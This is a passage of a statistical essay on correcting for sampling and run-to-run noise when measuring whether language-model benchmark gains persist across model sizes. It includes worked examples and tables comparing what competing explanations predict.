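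Noise that affects a whole task remains after the questions are split. For example, if the middle model tends to choose the letter that is most often correct, its score will rise on both halves. To remove this noise, the analyst needs two training runs of the middle model, one for each gain. Scoring one run on the first half of the questions and the other on the second half removes both kinds of noise from the covariance. Few developers train a large model twice, but the PolyPythias models would be suitable on the easier benchmarks. Using separate checkpoints from one run avoids the second training run, but removes only the variation within a run.

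The remaining check is to measure σ² and take it out of the calculation. Noise lowers the covariance of the gains by σ² and raises each variance by 2σ², so

estimated ρ = (observed covariance + σ²) / (observed variance − 2σ²)

when both gains have the same variance. If the noise differs between sizes, the covariance needs only the middle model's σ², and each variance needs the sum for the two models in that gain. Equal noise is doubtful for very small models, which Lourie and colleagues found to be much more sensitive to training settings than larger ones, although they measured loss and not task scores.

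σ² must be estimated from something other than the gains. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of changes to the design of small language models, initially ran each design once and estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most changes did nothing. This gave 0.0102 nats (a unit of loss), but repeated runs later implied a standard error of about 0.0018 for the same effects. The spread had mostly come from real differences, and treating it as noise would have hidden them.

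### A worked correction

Suppose an analyst has 60 tasks of 100 four-option questions and finds a correlation of exactly zero between successive gains. Each gain has a standard deviation of 8 points across tasks, and σ is 4.3 points, the value for a model that guesses. The observed variance is 64 and σ² is 18.5, so

estimated ρ = (0 + 18.5) / (64 − 37) = 18.5/27 = 0.68

A plot with no visible pattern could therefore come from tasks whose true gains are strongly related, but the corrected estimate is very uncertain. The observed correlation has a standard error of 0.13, and the correction more than doubles that error because it divides by 27 instead of 64. Including the uncertainty in the variances brings the standard error to about 0.37, so a 95% range would run from about zero to well above 1, the highest possible correlation.

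Its sign is a little clearer than its size, because the corrected covariance is just over two standard errors above zero. That is some evidence of persistence if σ really is 4.3 points. The next table shows how the estimate of ρ depends on σ when the observed correlation is zero or one standard error to either side.

| σ | Observed −0.13 | Observed 0 | Observed 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
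| 3 points | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4.3 points | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 5 points | 1.19 | 1.79 | 2.38 |

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so an estimate of 1.79 would mean that the analyst has overestimated the noise or that the observed gains happen to vary unusually little.

If the models share half of the noise variance, as Wang's rule of thumb implies, the correction should include only 9.2 of the 18.5, and the estimate falls from 0.68 to 0.20. The corrected covariance is then only about one standard error above zero. Models that guess probably share little noise, but they also have little true gain to measure. Better models are more likely to miss the same questions, so the smaller correction will often be right for them.

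When tasks differ in length, the correction uses the average of their noise variances, which is larger than the noise variance for a task of average length. If half the tasks have 50 questions and half have 150, the average length is 100, but the appropriate σ is 5.0 points, not the 4.3 points for a 100-question task. Using 4.3 in this example would give an impossible answer instead of a plausible one.

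Adding questions to each task improves precision more than adding tasks. If the true correlation is 0.68 and there is no run-to-run noise, increasing each task from 100 to 500 questions would cut the standard error from 0.37 to about 0.13. Matching that precision with 100-question tasks would take more than 500 tasks.

The correction can fail, as it does for the smallest Gopher models. Guessing on MMLU's tasks should give a σ of about 3.3 points. Removing that much noise changes the correlation between gains from −0.65 to −0.79, which looks like stronger evidence of a real reversal. But the models' scores varied more than guessing would explain, probably because of run-to-run noise. If the analyst treats all the variation in their scores as noise, the estimated true variance of the first gain is slightly below zero, and the correlation is undefined. The right value of σ lies between these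 extremes, and the published scores are not enough to find it.

### Tasks that rise and fall together

The standard errors above assume that the tasks are independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives some idea of how far this is from the truth, using the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. The study then fitted a logistic curve to each task's scores as a function of model size, and the average correlation between the residuals was 0.48.

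Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, which accounts for some of the original correlation. The remaining correlation of 0.48 means that a model that scores well for its size on one task tends to do so on others. The curves did not account for other differences between models, such as the amount or quality of training text.

These correlations compare models' scores on two tasks, whereas Vance's plots compare tasks' gains at two steps, so the correlations don't show whether gains persist. Every model could have the same rank on two tasks even if scores improved early on one and late on the other. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 also doesn't mean that a quarter of any correlation between gains comes from model size.

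The true margin of error is probably wider than the standard error formula gives, because some tasks are much more closely related than others. Before the adjustment for size, the rank correlation was 0.93 between two tasks about remembering the attributes of listed objects, and 0.11 between a task about sports and a logic puzzle called Web of Lies. If the middle model is better than expected by the same amount on every task, all the first gains rise together and the correlation across tasks doesn't change. But a middle model that is unusually good with lists would shift the gains on both list tasks together.

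The variation around the fitted curves is a poor estimate of σ². Size accounted for only 12% of the variation in scores on Web of Lies and 52% on Ruin Names, a task about humorous changes to names, and much of the rest presumably reflects real differences in how developers trained their models. A better test would take the families on the leaderboard with three or more sizes and calculate the gains within each. Most of the tasks have 250 questions, so σ from question sampling would be about 3 points or less. With 19 tasks, the correlation from one family would have a standard error of about 0.24. Averaging over many separately trained families would reduce that error and answer Gwern's objection that Vance had only one case.

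### What each explanation predicts

The checks are most useful together because each removes a different cause. If a negative correlation disappears when the two gains use separate questions, question-sampling noise probably caused it. If it disappears only when they use separate training runs, the cause was more likely something that affected the middle model's whole score on a task. If it remains after both checks, it could come from floors and ceilings, which the analyst can test by rescaling the scores and converting them to log-odds, or by comparing tasks with similar middle scores. If it still remains, tasks that improved early may truly have slowed down relative to the others.

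The table gives the expected correlation when only one explanation applies. In the last column, the tasks differ in how fast they improve, those differences persist, and the scores contain some noise.

| Check | Only noise | Only floors and ceilings | Persistent differences between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gains share the middle score) | About −0.5 | Positive or negative, depending on the mix of tasks | Positive, zero or negative, depending on the noise |
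| Gains with no model in common | About 0 | Positive or negative | Positive, but closer to 0 than ρ |
| Separate halves of the questions | About 0 for question-sampling noise, but still about −0.5 for noise that affects whole tasks | Nearly unchanged | Positive if little run-to-run noise remains, but closer to 0 than ρ |
| Separate runs of the middle model | About 0 for run-to-run noise, but still about −0.5 for question-sampling noise | Nearly unchanged | Positive if little question-sampling noise remains, but closer to 0 than ρ |
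| Removing σ² from the calculation | No stable value, because almost no true variance is left | Unchanged, because there is no noise to remove | Close to ρ on average, with a wide margin of error |
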